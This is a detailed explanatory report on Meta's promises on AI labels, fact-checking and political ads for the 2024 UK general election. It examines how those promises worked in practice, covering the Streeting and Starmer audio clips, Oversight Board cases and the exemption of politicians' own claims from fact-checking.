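# Meta's promises on AI labels, fact-checking and political ads for the 2024 UK general election

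## What Meta promised before the election

Meta is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In *How Meta Is Preparing for the 2024 UK General Election* (2024), a post published in early June 2024, Rebecca Stimson, Meta's public policy director for the UK, described how the company would protect the election from false information, covert influence campaigns and deceptive uses of artificial intelligence. The post was online by 10 June, when Attenborough (2024) quoted it at length in *Meta to focus on censoring “misinformation” and “hate speech”*, written for the Free Speech Union, a British campaign group.

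Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had called the election on 22 May for 4 July, so Meta published its plans between three and five weeks before polling day. The early date also cut short scrutiny by a parliamentary committee on national security, which, as Rowe reported in *Election warning about deepfakes*, had not yet questioned the responsible ministers about threats to the vote.

Much of the worry in those weeks concerned deepfakes, which are realistic video, images or audio made or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not. Fake recordings of Keir Starmer, then leader of the opposition, and Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had already spread widely online, as Hennings (2024) wrote for the Oxford Internet Institute in *Landslide Polling Predictions Leave Little Space for Digital Policy*. On 29 May the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science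 and AI, urged the communications regulator Ofcom and the Electoral Commission to act before polling day. Its researchers had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to Horton (2024) in *Time running out to counter AI threats before election*. The 112 included elections still to come in 2024, so the count could still rise.

The same researchers saw little sign that AI had changed any result. They worried more about voters being unable to tell what was real. UK Election Analysis' *The AI election that wasn't* cites a Turing Institute survey in which about 6% of respondents recalled seeing a political deepfake, while over 90% were concerned about the effect of deepfakes on trust or public opinion. Hennings relayed the argument that such alarm could itself do damage by leading people to distrust everything they read.

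On 21 May, the day before Sunak called the election, Parliament's Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy criticised the evidence it had received from Meta and five other technology companies. Its chair, Margaret Beckett, complained that each company was writing policies based on its own principles, and she objected to answers that merely repeated public material (Landi, 2024, *Tech firms ‘not doing enough’ to combat harmful content*). She wanted policies that outsiders could verify.

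### The four areas

Stimson began with misinformation. Meta would remove the most serious kinds, meaning content that could contribute to imminent violence or physical harm, and attempts to interfere with voting. Other false content would go to the third-party fact-checking programme, in which Meta pays independent organisations to rate posts. The UK partners were Full Fact, Reuters, Logically Facts and FactCheckNI. When they debunked a post, Meta would attach a warning label and show the post to fewer people. For the election, Stimson wrote, Meta had increased the partners' capacity to rate content and given them access to the Meta Content Library, a research tool with strong search. It would also use keyword detection to gather election-related posts in one place.

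Attenborough objected that no fact-checker is neutral enough for this job, citing Full Fact's past treatment of the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory. He also misread part of Stimson's plan when he said the fact-checkers would judge hate speech as well as misinformation. Under the plan, Meta itself removes hate speech under its own rules.

Meta promised to refuse ads containing debunked content. It would also refuse ads aimed at the UK that discouraged voting, questioned the legitimacy of the election or its outcome, or claimed victory too early. Political advertisers had to prove who they were and that they lived in the UK, and their ads had to carry a "Paid for by" line. Meta would list these ads in its public database, the Ad Library, along with the amount spent on them and some information about targeting. Advertisers also had to declare certain realistic content that they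 had created or altered digitally, a rule called the AI ad disclosure in this report.

The promises on generative AI dealt mainly with organic content, meaning ordinary user posts rather than paid ads. Meta would label photorealistic images from its own generator, Meta AI, and AI images from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Adobe, Midjourney and Shutterstock. Users could declare AI-made images, video or audio when posting, a new option known as self-disclosure. Meta could apply a more prominent High Risk label to digitally altered content that seemed especially likely to deceive the public on an important matter. Fact-checkers could also rate faked media "Altered", and Meta would then label it and show it lower in users' feeds. Automatic labelling covered only images, so a faked recording of a candidate's voice would get the standard label only if the person who posted it declared it.

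Stimson gave less detail on the other two areas, influence operations and candidate safety. She defined influence operations as coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate for a strategic goal. Meta had taken down more than 200 such covert networks since 2017. It also labelled state-controlled media and had blocked Russian state outlets in the UK. On candidate safety, she listed existing rules against hate speech, incitement and harassment, and promised that Meta would hold training sessions for candidates and work with the parties to encourage candidates to report abuse.

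Meta also promised a UK Elections Operations Centre to cover all of this work, with staff from its intelligence, engineering, policy, legal and other teams watching for threats and responding in real time. Stimson gave no opening date or staff numbers. An older entry in Meta's newsroom describes a similar elections "war room" that put experts from across the company in one place for the same purpose.

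Beckett's demand for verifiable policies suggests a test for each promise, namely what evidence would show that Meta had kept it.

| Promise | New or already practice | Evidence that would show Meta kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Four UK partners rate posts; Meta labels and demotes false ones | Already practice | UK figures for labelled posts, with the time each label took and the fall in views |
| More rating capacity, keyword grouping and the Content Library for fact-checkers | Extra support for the election; Meta had announced similar help for the EU vote | Accounts from the four partners of what they received and when |
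| No ads with debunked claims, or that discourage voting or attack the election's legitimacy | Already practice | Systematic searches of the Ad Library that find no such ads |
| Labels on AI images from Meta AI and six other companies | Images from Meta AI: already practice. Other companies' images: new in 2024 | Test posts using images from each company's tools |
| Self-disclosure for AI images, video and audio | New in 2024 | The option itself in the apps, and figures on its use |
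| High Risk label on seriously deceptive content | Announced by February 2024 | A list of UK posts that received it, and of posts Meta considered and left alone |
| AI ad disclosure | In force since January 2024 | Declared ads in the Ad Library, and independent checks for undeclared ones |
| Identity checks, "Paid for by" lines and the Ad Library | Already practice; the scheme dates from 2018 | The Ad Library's own records, checked for political ads that escaped the rules |
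| Action against covert networks; labels on state media | Already practice | Meta's quarterly threat reports, compared with outside investigations |
| UK Elections Operations Centre | New for this election, in an established format | A published account of what it detected and did |
| Training and protection for candidates | Rules already in place; sessions arranged for the election | Session dates, attendance, and candidates' experience of reporting abuse |

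### A familiar text

Meta reused most of this from an earlier post about the EU elections. *How Meta Is Preparing for the EU's 2024 Parliament Elections* (2024), published in February by Marco Pancini, Meta's head of EU affairs, has the same structure and, for long stretches, the same sentences. Both posts cite lessons from more than 200 elections, more than $20 billion of investment since 2016 and a safety and security workforce of around 40,000. The passages on the High Risk label and the AI ad disclosure match word for word. Stimson's post names the UK's Online Safety Act in place of the EU's Digital Services Act and code of practice on disinformation.

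Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, had described the company's approach as "broadly consistent over many years" in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* (2023). Stimson had briefed the press before the previous general election, and Facebook (2019), as the company was then called, published her remarks as *How Facebook Has Prepared for the 2019 UK General Election*. A tested system may well work better than one built in six weeks, but reusing a policy means that a reader has to look at the differences to learn what Meta planned for the UK in particular.

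The UK post added a fourth area, candidate safety. It also said that Meta had already added the self-disclosure feature, which the EU post said it "will" add, and that the feature now covered images too. Stimson also announced an advertising campaign on Facebook and Instagram to make people aware of Meta's election tools.

The UK post was also harder to check than the EU one. Pancini reported that over 68 million pieces of content viewed in the EU between July and December 2023 carried fact-checking labels, and that Meta had removed 430,000 ads there over the same period for lacking a disclaimer. Stimson gave no UK figure for either, so there was no baseline for judging the campaign period. The EU post also described a project to train fact-checkers to evaluate AI-generated media, while the UK post described no similar project.

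Stimson also left out Pancini's warning that Meta "may apply penalties" to users who failed to declare AI-generated video or audio. Stimson described self-disclosure only as a feature for people to use, so British readers of the post would have thought it was optional. But in a letter of 11 June to the US senator Mark Warner, Meta (2024) stated that users had to declare realistic AI-generated video and audio and that it might penalise those who did not.

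### What the qualifications allowed

Stimson promised to label images from the six other companies "as they implement their plans" to mark the images their tools produce. Clegg had stated this condition more plainly in a February 2024 update, which said Meta would label images when it could detect industry-standard signs that AI had made them. If a company on the list had not started marking its images by 4 July, Meta could leave all of that company's images unlabelled without breaking the promise. The promise did not cover images from generators outside the list.

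The AI ad disclosure applied "in certain cases". Clegg had listed these cases in November 2023. They include a real person shown saying or doing something they did not, a realistic person who does not exist, a realistic event that did not happen, and altered footage of a real event. The rule does not cover AI-written text or obviously artificial pictures. Stimson left the list out, so a voter could not tell from her post alone whether a particular ad needed a declaration.

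The High Risk label had the loosest wording. Meta said it "may add a more prominent label" if it determined that content created "a particularly high risk of materially deceiving the public on a matter of importance", and it could interpret each of those terms itself. Meta could agree that a convincing fake of a party leader on the eve of the poll was dangerous, do nothing, and still keep its promise. It also set no deadline, so a label could arrive after polling day, too late to help voters.

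Meta's other promises are qualified more mildly. It said AI-generated content was "eligible" for fact-checking, but did not commit to having any of it checked. It also said it would make election content "easier" to find, but not by how much. The rules on ads are firmer. The statement "We don't allow ads that contain debunked content" is unqualified, so even one such ad running during the campaign would be evidence that Meta had failed to enforce its rule.

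### A voluntary accord and an unfinished law

Stimson cited one outside commitment specifically about AI and elections. Meta and other technology companies had signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the conference on 16 February 2024. Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok were also there, and twelve more companies, including X, were joining, according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024).

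The accord covers realistic recordings and pictures made with AI that misrepresent what candidates, election officials or other important people in an election look like, say or do. It also covers AI fakes that mislead voters about the time, place or method of voting. The signatories acknowledged that ordinary editing can also produce deceptive content, which they called "cheapfakes", but their commitments concern AI.

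The signatories called the accord a "voluntary framework", and its eight commitments are cautious. They committed to "seeking to detect" deceptive content on their platforms and "seeking to appropriately address" what they found. The methods they might use include reading the markers that AI companies embed in files, letting users declare AI content when they upload it, and adding context to realistic fakes. Meta's promises on AI labels closely match these methods. Critics could hold Meta to the accord's text but could not compel it to comply, as the accord has no auditor and no penalty. A signatory can also go some way towards meeting the transparency commitment by publishing its own policies.

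British law did little to fill the gap either. The Online Safety Act, which Stimson cited as part of the framework behind Meta's work, had become law in October 2023. Full Fact (2024), itself one of Meta's paid partners, found that the Act explicitly mentioned misinformation only twice, in provisions for an Ofcom advisory committee and for a wider duty on Ofcom to promote media literacy. The charity concluded that the Act did not set out how to protect citizens from home-grown electoral disinformation.

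Section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) created a narrow offence of false communication. The sender must know that the information is false and must intend it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience. Someone who fakes a politician's voice to win votes may intend no such harm to the people who hear it. The campaign group Good Law Project was more hopeful, arguing in *Ofcom must revise rules on political deepfakes* that the Act had provisions that could help protect voters from political deepfakes. In April 2025, the government and Ofcom were still giving MPs different accounts of whether the Act covers misinformation, according to Computer Weekly's *Government and Ofcom disagree about scope of Online Safety Act* (2025).

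The dispute made little practical difference to the election of 4 July 2024. Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee criticises big tech response to election threats* reports that Ofcom told Beckett's committee in March that its new powers would probably come into force only after the election. Even once in force, the Act would depend heavily on what companies choose to promise. Writing about health misinformation, Full Fact noted that the law requires platforms to enforce their terms of service consistently. That helps only where a company has a relevant policy, which it can change.

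## How AI labels on ordinary posts worked and what they missed

During the campaign, an ordinary post on Facebook, Instagram or Threads could carry one of two AI labels. Meta's software attached the standard AI info label when it found certain data in an image file, or when the user declared that the content was made with AI. Meta's policy staff could also add the more prominent High Risk label. Meta explained little of this in public, and most of the detail comes from the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions on individual posts. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on those posts, but only has to respond to its wider recommendations.

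### Three routes to a label

Automatic labelling depends on the AI tool as well as on Meta. When someone generates a picture, the tool may embed provenance metadata, which records how the tool made it. Meta's software looks for this metadata when a user posts the picture and adds the label if it finds any. Tools use different formats. As the press standards body IPTC explains in *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, Meta AI writes a field called Digital Source Type into the image's header, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini use C2PA, the main technical standard for such metadata. A platform that checks for only one format will miss images marked in the other. Some generators embed no metadata, and users can easily strip it before posting, as the Oversight Board noted in *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

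Self-disclosure relies on users to declare their AI content. A Meta help page lists a realistic video of people in an outdoor market and an audio file of two people talking as content that they must declare. Images are exempt. Meta told the Board that it penalises users only after repeated failures, and only once staff have taken up the case. It may then limit the distribution of their posts or temporarily suspend some account features. This approach works for people who use AI openly but does little about someone who wants viewers to believe a fake.

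In 2025 Meta told the Board that it could automatically identify and label only static images. The same limit applied during the UK campaign. Early in 2024, PhoneArena's *Meta will begin to label AI-generated content across Facebook, Instagram, and Threads* described Meta as relying on users to label video and audio. In its later account of the system it launched in May 2024, Meta mentions only "AI image indicators" and user declarations.

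Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply the High Risk label, after reviewing a post that someone has escalated to them. The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision on a disputed recording from Iraq, *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*, set out the criteria. The content must pose the high risk of deceiving the public that Stimson had mentioned, and there must be reliable indicators that someone created or altered it digitally. The evidence can come from outside Meta, for instance from a fact-checker who cites a detection tool or a forensic expert. When Meta is less sure, the label reads "This content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real". A second version, for content with reliable signs of AI, omits "may".

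Some of these details may postdate the UK election, but Clegg announced the deception test before it, in February 2024, according to NPR's *Meta will start labeling AI-generated images on Instagram and Facebook* (2024).

Meta told the Board that it neither demotes posts with any of these labels nor stops recommending them. Users who try to reshare a post with a High Risk label may see a warning first, but not if they share it as an Instagram story or a Facebook reel.

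### A policy revised during the campaign

The labels grew out of a case about a video of US President Joe Biden. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) describes how a Facebook user posted a clip of him exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left the clip up, and the Oversight Board agreed that it broke no rule because nobody had used AI to alter it. But the Board thought the rule made little sense. In February 2024 it urged Meta to extend the rule to audio and to footage showing people doing things they had not done, as well as saying things they had not said, regardless of the technology used. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*, the Board also asked Meta to label such content instead of removing it, unless it broke another rule.

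Meta announced a new AI labelling policy on 5 April 2024 and began adding labels in May, the month Sunak called the election. The standard label initially read "Made with AI". It soon appeared on real photographs with only light retouching, because editing tools can leave the same markers in a file as image generators do. Meta changed the wording to the vaguer "AI info" on 1 July, three days before polling, so British users saw a label that was sometimes wrong about real pictures for nearly the whole campaign. In September Meta moved the label for AI-edited content into the post's menu, where users have to look for it, but kept the label visible on fully generated content.

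Meta kept removing videos under its old rule until July, so the old and new approaches overlapped for most of the campaign. But the old rule covered only video, not faked sound recordings.

### The Streeting and Starmer recordings

Two disputed recordings circulated in the last days of the campaign. In the first, a voice sounding like Wes Streeting, Labour's shadow health secretary, swears at a man who asks about the killing of innocent Palestinians and replies that he does not care. Streeting called the clip an obvious fake. Full Fact's *No evidence audio clip supposedly of Wes Streeting comments about Palestinian deaths* (2024), published the day before the vote, reported no evidence that it was genuine. But the charity could not establish whether someone had generated it with AI, edited it in another way or hired an impersonator. The clip had no identifiable background noise, and no names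 apart from "Wes", to settle the matter.

The account that posted it had existed only since June and had a record of posting manipulated media about senior Labour politicians, according to Wood (2024), in *Social media user ‘sworn at by Streeting’ has history of fake videos*. Streeting had already been a target at the start of June, when X users shared a BBC interview in which he seemed to call fellow politician Diane Abbott a "silly woman". Full Fact's *Clip supposedly showing Wes Streeting call Diane Abbott a ‘silly woman’* (2024) found no such comment in the original programme.

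In the other recording, a voice resembling Keir Starmer's complains about holding the Labour conference in Liverpool every year and says that he hates the city. It dated from October 2023, and users began sharing it again on 1 July 2024. Fact-checkers disagreed about how someone had made it:

- Check Your Fact's *No, Audio Does Not Show Keir Starmer Disparaging Liverpool* (2024) attributed it to AI without qualification.
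- Full Fact's *No evidence old audio clip supposedly of Keir Starmer saying he hates* (2024) left the question open, as with Streeting.
- Mashishi (2024), in *Starmer Liverpool audio reshared ahead of the U.K. election is likely voice-cloned*, writing for Meta's partner Logically Facts, consulted two academics who thought it sounded AI-generated.

The detection tools that Mashishi tried produced opposite results. Itisaar classified the clip as fake with a confidence of 0.97 out of 1, while Deepfake Total put the chance of a fake at 0.9%. One of Deepfake Total's developers told her that conference noise in the background had probably distorted the result, and that the low score meant little in this case. Anyone at Meta who ran only one tool could have reached either conclusion, depending on which tool they used.

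Meta's automatic system did not handle audio or video, so it could not have used provenance metadata to label either clip. Self-disclosure was also unlikely to work. The account that posted the Streeting clip claimed to have confronted him on the campaign trail, and a disclosure would have exposed that claim as false. Someone who reshared the Starmer clip in good faith might not have known there was anything to disclose.

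That left the High Risk label. A fake of the likely next prime minister, three days before the vote, was surely a matter of public importance. The condition that was harder to meet was reliable evidence that the audio had been digitally created or altered. The academics' opinions and the Itisaar score might have been enough for the Starmer clip, and the cautious version of the label seems designed for this degree of doubt. The evidence for Streeting was weaker. If an impersonator had spoken into a microphone, neither AI label would have been correct, however misleading the clip was, but a fact-check could still cover that possibility. Full Fact rated the Starmer clip false rather than "Altered" under Meta's programme, which fits its uncertainty about how the clip was made.

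Neither Full Fact nor Mashishi mentions an AI label on the Facebook copies. This is weak evidence that they had none, because fact-checkers do not always record labels. It is unclear whether Meta used the High Risk label on any post about the UK election. In March 2026 the Board was still asking Meta to report how many of these labels it applied each quarter.

The recordings are also stronger evidence about X than about Meta. One X post of the Streeting clip had over 823,000 views when Full Fact wrote about it, and one of the Starmer clip had over 400,000. Full Fact found both clips on Facebook too, but gave no view counts. The accounts that had pushed the "silly woman" video and other faked clips of Labour politicians also operated on X, according to the BBC's *Labour’s Wes Streeting among victims of deepfake smear network on X*. Readers' notes on X identified several of those clips as fakes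 within hours. The two recordings are evidence of a gap in the design of Meta's labels, but not that large numbers of Facebook users heard them.

People were posting the Starmer clip on Facebook again on the eve of Labour's 2025 conference, and Full Fact again rated it false, as it reported in *Debunked Keir Starmer audio reappears ahead of Labour conference in Liverpool* (2025).

### Hundreds of millions of labels

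Meta has published one large count of its AI info labels, covering 1 to 29 October 2024. In that period, Meta recorded over 360 million labelled items on Facebook, over 330 million on Instagram and over 730,000 on Threads. It counted an item only if the label had appeared on at least one user's screen.

Users rarely interacted with the labels. Facebook users saw them over 380 billion times and clicked or otherwise acted on them about 26 million times, or roughly once in every 15,000 views. The rate on Instagram was slightly lower. Users can read "AI info" without clicking, but the label by itself gives no detail.

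The figures do not cover the UK campaign. They begin almost three months after polling day, and after the September change to labels on edited content. Meta did not break them down by country or separate political posts from others, such as holiday pictures with an AI-generated sky. It also did not estimate how many AI-generated items had gone unlabelled, so 360 million could represent most of the AI content on Facebook or a small part of it.

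### What audits and later cases found

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has tested automatic labelling. For its March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms. Instagram labelled 15 of the 105 images, or 14%, the worst result of the five. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67%. In an October 2025 audit, Indicator published 516 AI posts across the same platforms and found correct labels on 169. Meta regularly missed content from its own AI tools, and the companies did not dispute the findings.

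These were small tests from 2025 and 2026, so Instagram's 14% cannot be used as its success rate for June 2024. But the tests were fairly easy, because all three toolmakers were on the list of companies whose images Meta had promised to label, and the reporter was not trying to deceive anyone. A person spreading political fakes could choose a tool that leaves no metadata.

The Iraqi recording shows how the High Risk label worked in an election three months after the British one. In October 2024, less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan voted, a party-affiliated news outlet with about 4 million followers posted audio in which two politicians from a rival party seemed to be planning to rig the result. Two users reported the post, and Meta closed the reports without human review. One of Meta's systems had also flagged the post for a check because it was likely to spread, but Meta dropped the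 check because the post was not viral enough. The post received about 200,000 views.

Meanwhile, Meta's election team found three other posts with the same audio and over 1.5 million views between them. It consulted a news organisation and a civil society partner, concluded that the audio was probably fake, and gave those posts the High Risk label, but left the reported post unlabelled. Meta said that if it labelled every copy, it might also label posts that debunked the recording. The Board called this selective approach "incoherent and unjustifiable" and noted that Meta had already agreed, after the Biden case, to label all identical copies.

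Meta said in *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025) that it had recently updated its internal guidance so that a High Risk label would also go on identical copies, except where the user was clearly condemning or debunking the content. So a High Risk label on one copy of the Starmer clip in July 2024, before the update, might well have left the others unlabelled.

The Israel-Iran case was worse because no label appeared anywhere. In June 2025 a Facebook page posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings and presented it as live footage from Haifa. The video drew over 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but no Meta employee reviewed it and no fact-checker rated it. When the Board took up the case, Meta decided that too much time had passed for a label to be useful. The Board ruled that the video should have had a High Risk AI label, and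 found other versions circulating weeks later without labels. The Board had reached a similar conclusion the previous November about a protest video with false pro-Duterte chants, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*.

The Board asked Meta to use the High Risk labels far more often and to write separate rules for AI content. On 8 May 2026, Meta declined to write separate rules and said that it was assessing whether more frequent labels were feasible, according to the Board's co-chair, Khaled Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. He pointed out that some earlier recommendations had been under similar assessment for over two years.

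Full Fact's *Revealed*, an investigation from May 2026, identified 11 Facebook pages posting invented stories about British politicians, mostly flattering ones about Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK. In one story, Farage and his partner rescued 47 dogs from a failing shelter. Over 100 such posts received more than 380,000 reactions in total, and many commenters seemed to believe them. For 10 of the 11 pages, at least one account behind the page appeared to be in Vietnam.

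Some of the pictures had the visible watermark of Google's Gemini, and others had SynthID, Google's invisible one. Meta had promised in 2024 to label images from companies including Google, so these posts could have tested that promise, but Full Fact did not record whether they carried an AI info label. It identified the images as AI-generated from the watermarks and visual errors. After Full Fact contacted Meta, the company removed six remaining pages under its rules on harmful misinformation and inauthentic behaviour, which would have applied with or without a label.

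### Labels instead of removal

The argument for labelling is that it restricts speech less than removal does. A labelled post stays up for readers to judge, even if the company has misjudged it or the user meant it as satire. Meta adopted this approach at the Board's urging, and the Board has continued to defend it. In the Kurdistan case it found that a label was the least intrusive way to warn voters, and in the Israel-Iran case it repeated that preventing people from being misled does not by itself justify restricting expression. The argument is a serious one, particularly in an election, when a company that removes political posts may remove true ones.

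This approach depends on the labels appearing. The Oversight Board has warned that labelling only a small share of manipulated content can make everything else look trustworthy. Some of its members also think a label does too little if Meta keeps recommending the post.

A British case divided the Board on this point. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a deepfake of a Labour councillor in Scotland that made her appear to excuse rape by refugees. The councillor reported it, but no one at Meta reviewed it. When the Board intervened, Meta concluded that the video broke no rules and did not merit an AI label. In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026), the majority ordered its removal as hate speech against refugees. If the video had not been hateful, most members would have kept it up with a High Risk AI label. One minority preferred the milder AI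 info label. Another would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels. The video had only about 5,000 views, but a local politician has fewer ways than Starmer or Streeting to tell voters that a clip is fake.

Meta has since partly addressed the criticism. On 2 December 2026 it announced that users must label realistic AI-generated images as well as video and audio, and that it would limit the reach of posts it caught without a label. It will also stop recommending repeat offenders' accounts to new users. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, questioned whether Meta would enforce this effectively, because her publication had repeatedly found realistic AI videos of child abuse that Meta had failed to remove.

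## Fact-checking, and how much AI content the campaign saw

An AI label describes how a picture or recording was made. Meta leaves most decisions about whether a post is true to the four UK partners in its third-party fact-checking programme. It also bases its claim that AI did little damage in the 2024 elections on ratings from partners like these.

### How a post gets a rating

According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company's software identifies posts that look like misinformation, partly from users flagging them as false and comments expressing disbelief. Meta may show a suspect post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Fact-checkers can also find posts themselves, and they decide what to rate. At Facebook's 2019 briefing, product manager Antonia Woodford described a queue of suspect posts from which fact-checkers chose.

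The fact-checker then investigates, for instance by calling sources or authenticating an image, and picks one of six ratings. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* defined them on 10 May 2024, shortly before the campaign. The consequences below come from Meta's April 2025 account, but Meta (2024) described much the same penalties in November 2024.

| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
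|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, fake quotes, real footage offered as proof of an unrelated event | Adds a notice, cuts distribution sharply, refuses it in ads |
| Altered | Images, audio or video that someone has edited or synthesised in a misleading way | The same |
| Partly false | Factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims | Adds a notice, cuts distribution less, refuses it in ads |
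| Missing context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice, stops recommending it, refuses it in ads |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not spot at once | Attaches the fact-checker's article on Facebook, without a warning |
| True | No inaccurate or misleading information | The same as for satire |

Full Fact's *How our fact checking work with Meta makes a real-world difference* (2025) gives two examples from the campaign. One was a false claim that the Conservative politician Suella Braverman had used parliamentary expenses to pay her parents' energy bills. The other was an altered photograph that showed Keir Starmer sitting with Jimmy Savile, the late broadcaster and sex offender. The original picture showed Starmer with Gordon Brown.

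After a fact-checker rates an image like the Savile one, Meta's software looks for identical and nearly identical copies and adds the notice to those too. Meta warns users who try to share the image and notifies those who already have. Accounts that keep sharing False or Altered content lose reach and the right to advertise for a time. But Meta does not generally extend a notice to posts that make the same claim in different words, because a small change in phrasing can change whether a claim is true. This protects accurate posts from mistaken warnings, but it also means that a rumour like the one about Braverman can keep spreading without a notice if people keep rewording it.

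Under the May 2024 definition, fact-checkers do not apply the Altered rating to media that already has one of Meta's AI labels or another clear disclosure of AI. If the post also makes a separate false claim, they may give it a different rating. An Altered rating sharply reduces a post's reach, while an AI label does not. In principle, a realistic fake with a small "AI info" label could therefore reach more people than the same fake without one.

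Stimson described the extra capacity and the access to the Meta Content Library that she had promised fact-checkers as already in place, while the keyword grouping was still to come. These are Meta's own claims, and her post gives no figure for the extra capacity. In its annual report, Full Fact (2025) was still asking for secure, real-time access to platform data that is not always public, which suggests that the Library had not met all of its needs.

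### The exemption for politicians

The programme excludes much of what politicians say. In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*, Clegg (2019) announced that the company would not send politicians' posts or ads to its fact-checkers, which had been its policy for over a year. He argued that voters should judge politicians for themselves and that no private company should referee everything they say. Stimson told reporters before the 2019 UK election that the exemption also covered political parties. She pointed out that no British regulator polices the truth of party leaflets or billboards either.

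Facebook's definition of a politician, which Poynter (2019) reported that November, included candidates, office holders, many of their appointees, parties and party leaders. Clegg said that if a politician shared a link, photo or video that fact-checkers had already debunked, the company would demote it and refuse it in ads, so the exemption covered politicians' own words and material but not debunked content from other people.

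Stimson's June 2024 post did not mention the exemption, which was almost certainly still in force. A Meta policy that Snopes (2022) quoted excluded politicians' posts and ads from fact-checking. The ratings guide of May 2024 excluded clips of politicians' authentic speech from the Missing context rating and referred fact-checkers to Meta's definition of a politician. Meta's *Content that fact-checkers prioritise*, updated in March 2025, still listed politicians' speech among the things fact-checkers do not prioritise.

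For example, Conservative ads in the last full week of the campaign warned of "Labour's national ULEZ", "coming to a road near you this July". The Ultra-Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) is a London scheme that charges people for driving more polluting vehicles. Byline Times (2024) reported on 27 June that the party had paid for hundreds of these ads on Facebook. According to DeSmog's *Tories Spend Tens of Thousands on Ads Spreading Bogus Driving Tax Claims* (2024), the party's ads about driving taxes reached millions of people.

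Full Fact's *Is Labour planning a ‘national ULEZ’?* (2024), published on 28 June, called the claim misleading. Labour had supported clean air zones in the past and its manifesto did not rule out road charging, but Full Fact found no specific evidence of a national scheme, let alone one due in July. A search of the Ad Library suggested there might be more than 800 versions of the ad. Full Fact did not count them all, but the versions it sampled appeared to differ only in the place they named, such as Stevenage.

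Meta could have kept running all 800 versions until polling day without breaking its own rule, though a voter who had read Stimson's promise to refuse ads with debunked content might have expected Meta to reject them. *Misinformation*, the Meta advertising policy behind that promise, bans content that third-party fact-checkers have debunked, but under the exemption they do not rate a party's own ads for Meta. Full Fact could publish its verdict on its own website, but that verdict had no force on Facebook.

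Most of the ads seem to have stopped on 28 June, the day Full Fact published, but Full Fact did not establish who stopped them. The party may have withdrawn them, or they may have reached the end of their planned run, so the date is poor evidence that Meta stepped in.

Parties and candidates kept making other claims after fact-checkers had examined them. Full Fact's *Political parties repeat familiar claims in Facebook ads* describes a Conservative ad claiming that Labour would need an extra £2,094 from each household, a figure the charity had already found unreliable. Full Fact also used an AI tool to search 76,663 Facebook posts by 1,500 candidates for claims it had already checked. It found 311 repeats, a small share of the posts, though the tool could not detect claims that Full Fact had not checked. Of the repeats, 188 were versions of the Conservatives' £2,000 tax claim, 111 of them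 posted after the fact-check came out. Another 43 repeated Labour's claim that its energy policy would cut bills by £300.

Fact-checkers dislike the exemption. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists*, a study published in July 2026, drew on 20 interviews and a small survey of fact-checkers in the EU, where the same rule applies. One interviewee called Meta's restrictions "entirely arbitrary". Another objected that the programme covers people with a small following while politicians can spread disinformation without risking a penalty from the platform. Many partners still check politicians on their own sites, but Facebook users see no warning on the post.

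Clegg's argument still has some force during a campaign. If Meta had cut the reach of one party's posts a week before the vote, on the advice of organisations it pays, it would have looked like a participant in the election. The ULEZ verdict depended partly on what Labour had failed to rule out, which is the kind of question parties argue about all the time. The argument is weaker for ads, since Clegg himself said the company should apply stricter standards to content it is paid to run.

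### What Full Fact did, and who paid

Full Fact spent more than 450 hours monitoring the campaign. Its AI tools went through over 136 million words in 142,909 articles, transcripts and social media posts, and 18 extra volunteers helped with the checking. The charity produced about 217 verdicts on claims or repeated claims and published over 150 articles and videos.

These totals cover all of Full Fact's election work, including checks on party leaders that the Meta programme would not take, so they don't show how many posts got a warning on Facebook. For a rough sense of scale, Full Fact checked 2,596 cases for the programme between January 2019 and January 2025, or about 36 a month.

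Meta pays for that part of the work. According to Press Gazette, it gave Full Fact £353,475 in 2024, and big technology companies have supplied more than a third of the charity's income for several years. Full Fact states that its funders have no input into its editorial decisions, but it has a financial interest in the programme's survival, which is relevant to its claims about the programme's benefits.

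Full Fact says it cannot measure those benefits because Meta does not give it the data. It cites Meta's own research, which found that 95% of people do not click through to view a post with a fact-check label. That is encouraging, but a warning does not help people who saw the post before the fact-checker reviewed it, and only Meta knows how many did.

### Less than 1% of what?

In his December review of the year, *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections*, Clegg (2024) wrote that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up "less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation" during the main election periods. He said the feared wave of deepfakes had not arrived "in a significant way" and that Meta's existing policies had been enough to reduce the risk. Dang reported for Reuters that Clegg also told reporters Meta had been able to label or remove AI misinformation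 quickly, though his post gives no response times.

The percentage pools 11 elections, including India, Indonesia, Brazil and the United States. Clegg gave neither a UK share nor the number of ratings behind the total. He did publish a UK figure for Meta's election day reminder, which reached 43.6 million people, so Meta can break down at least some of its election data by country.

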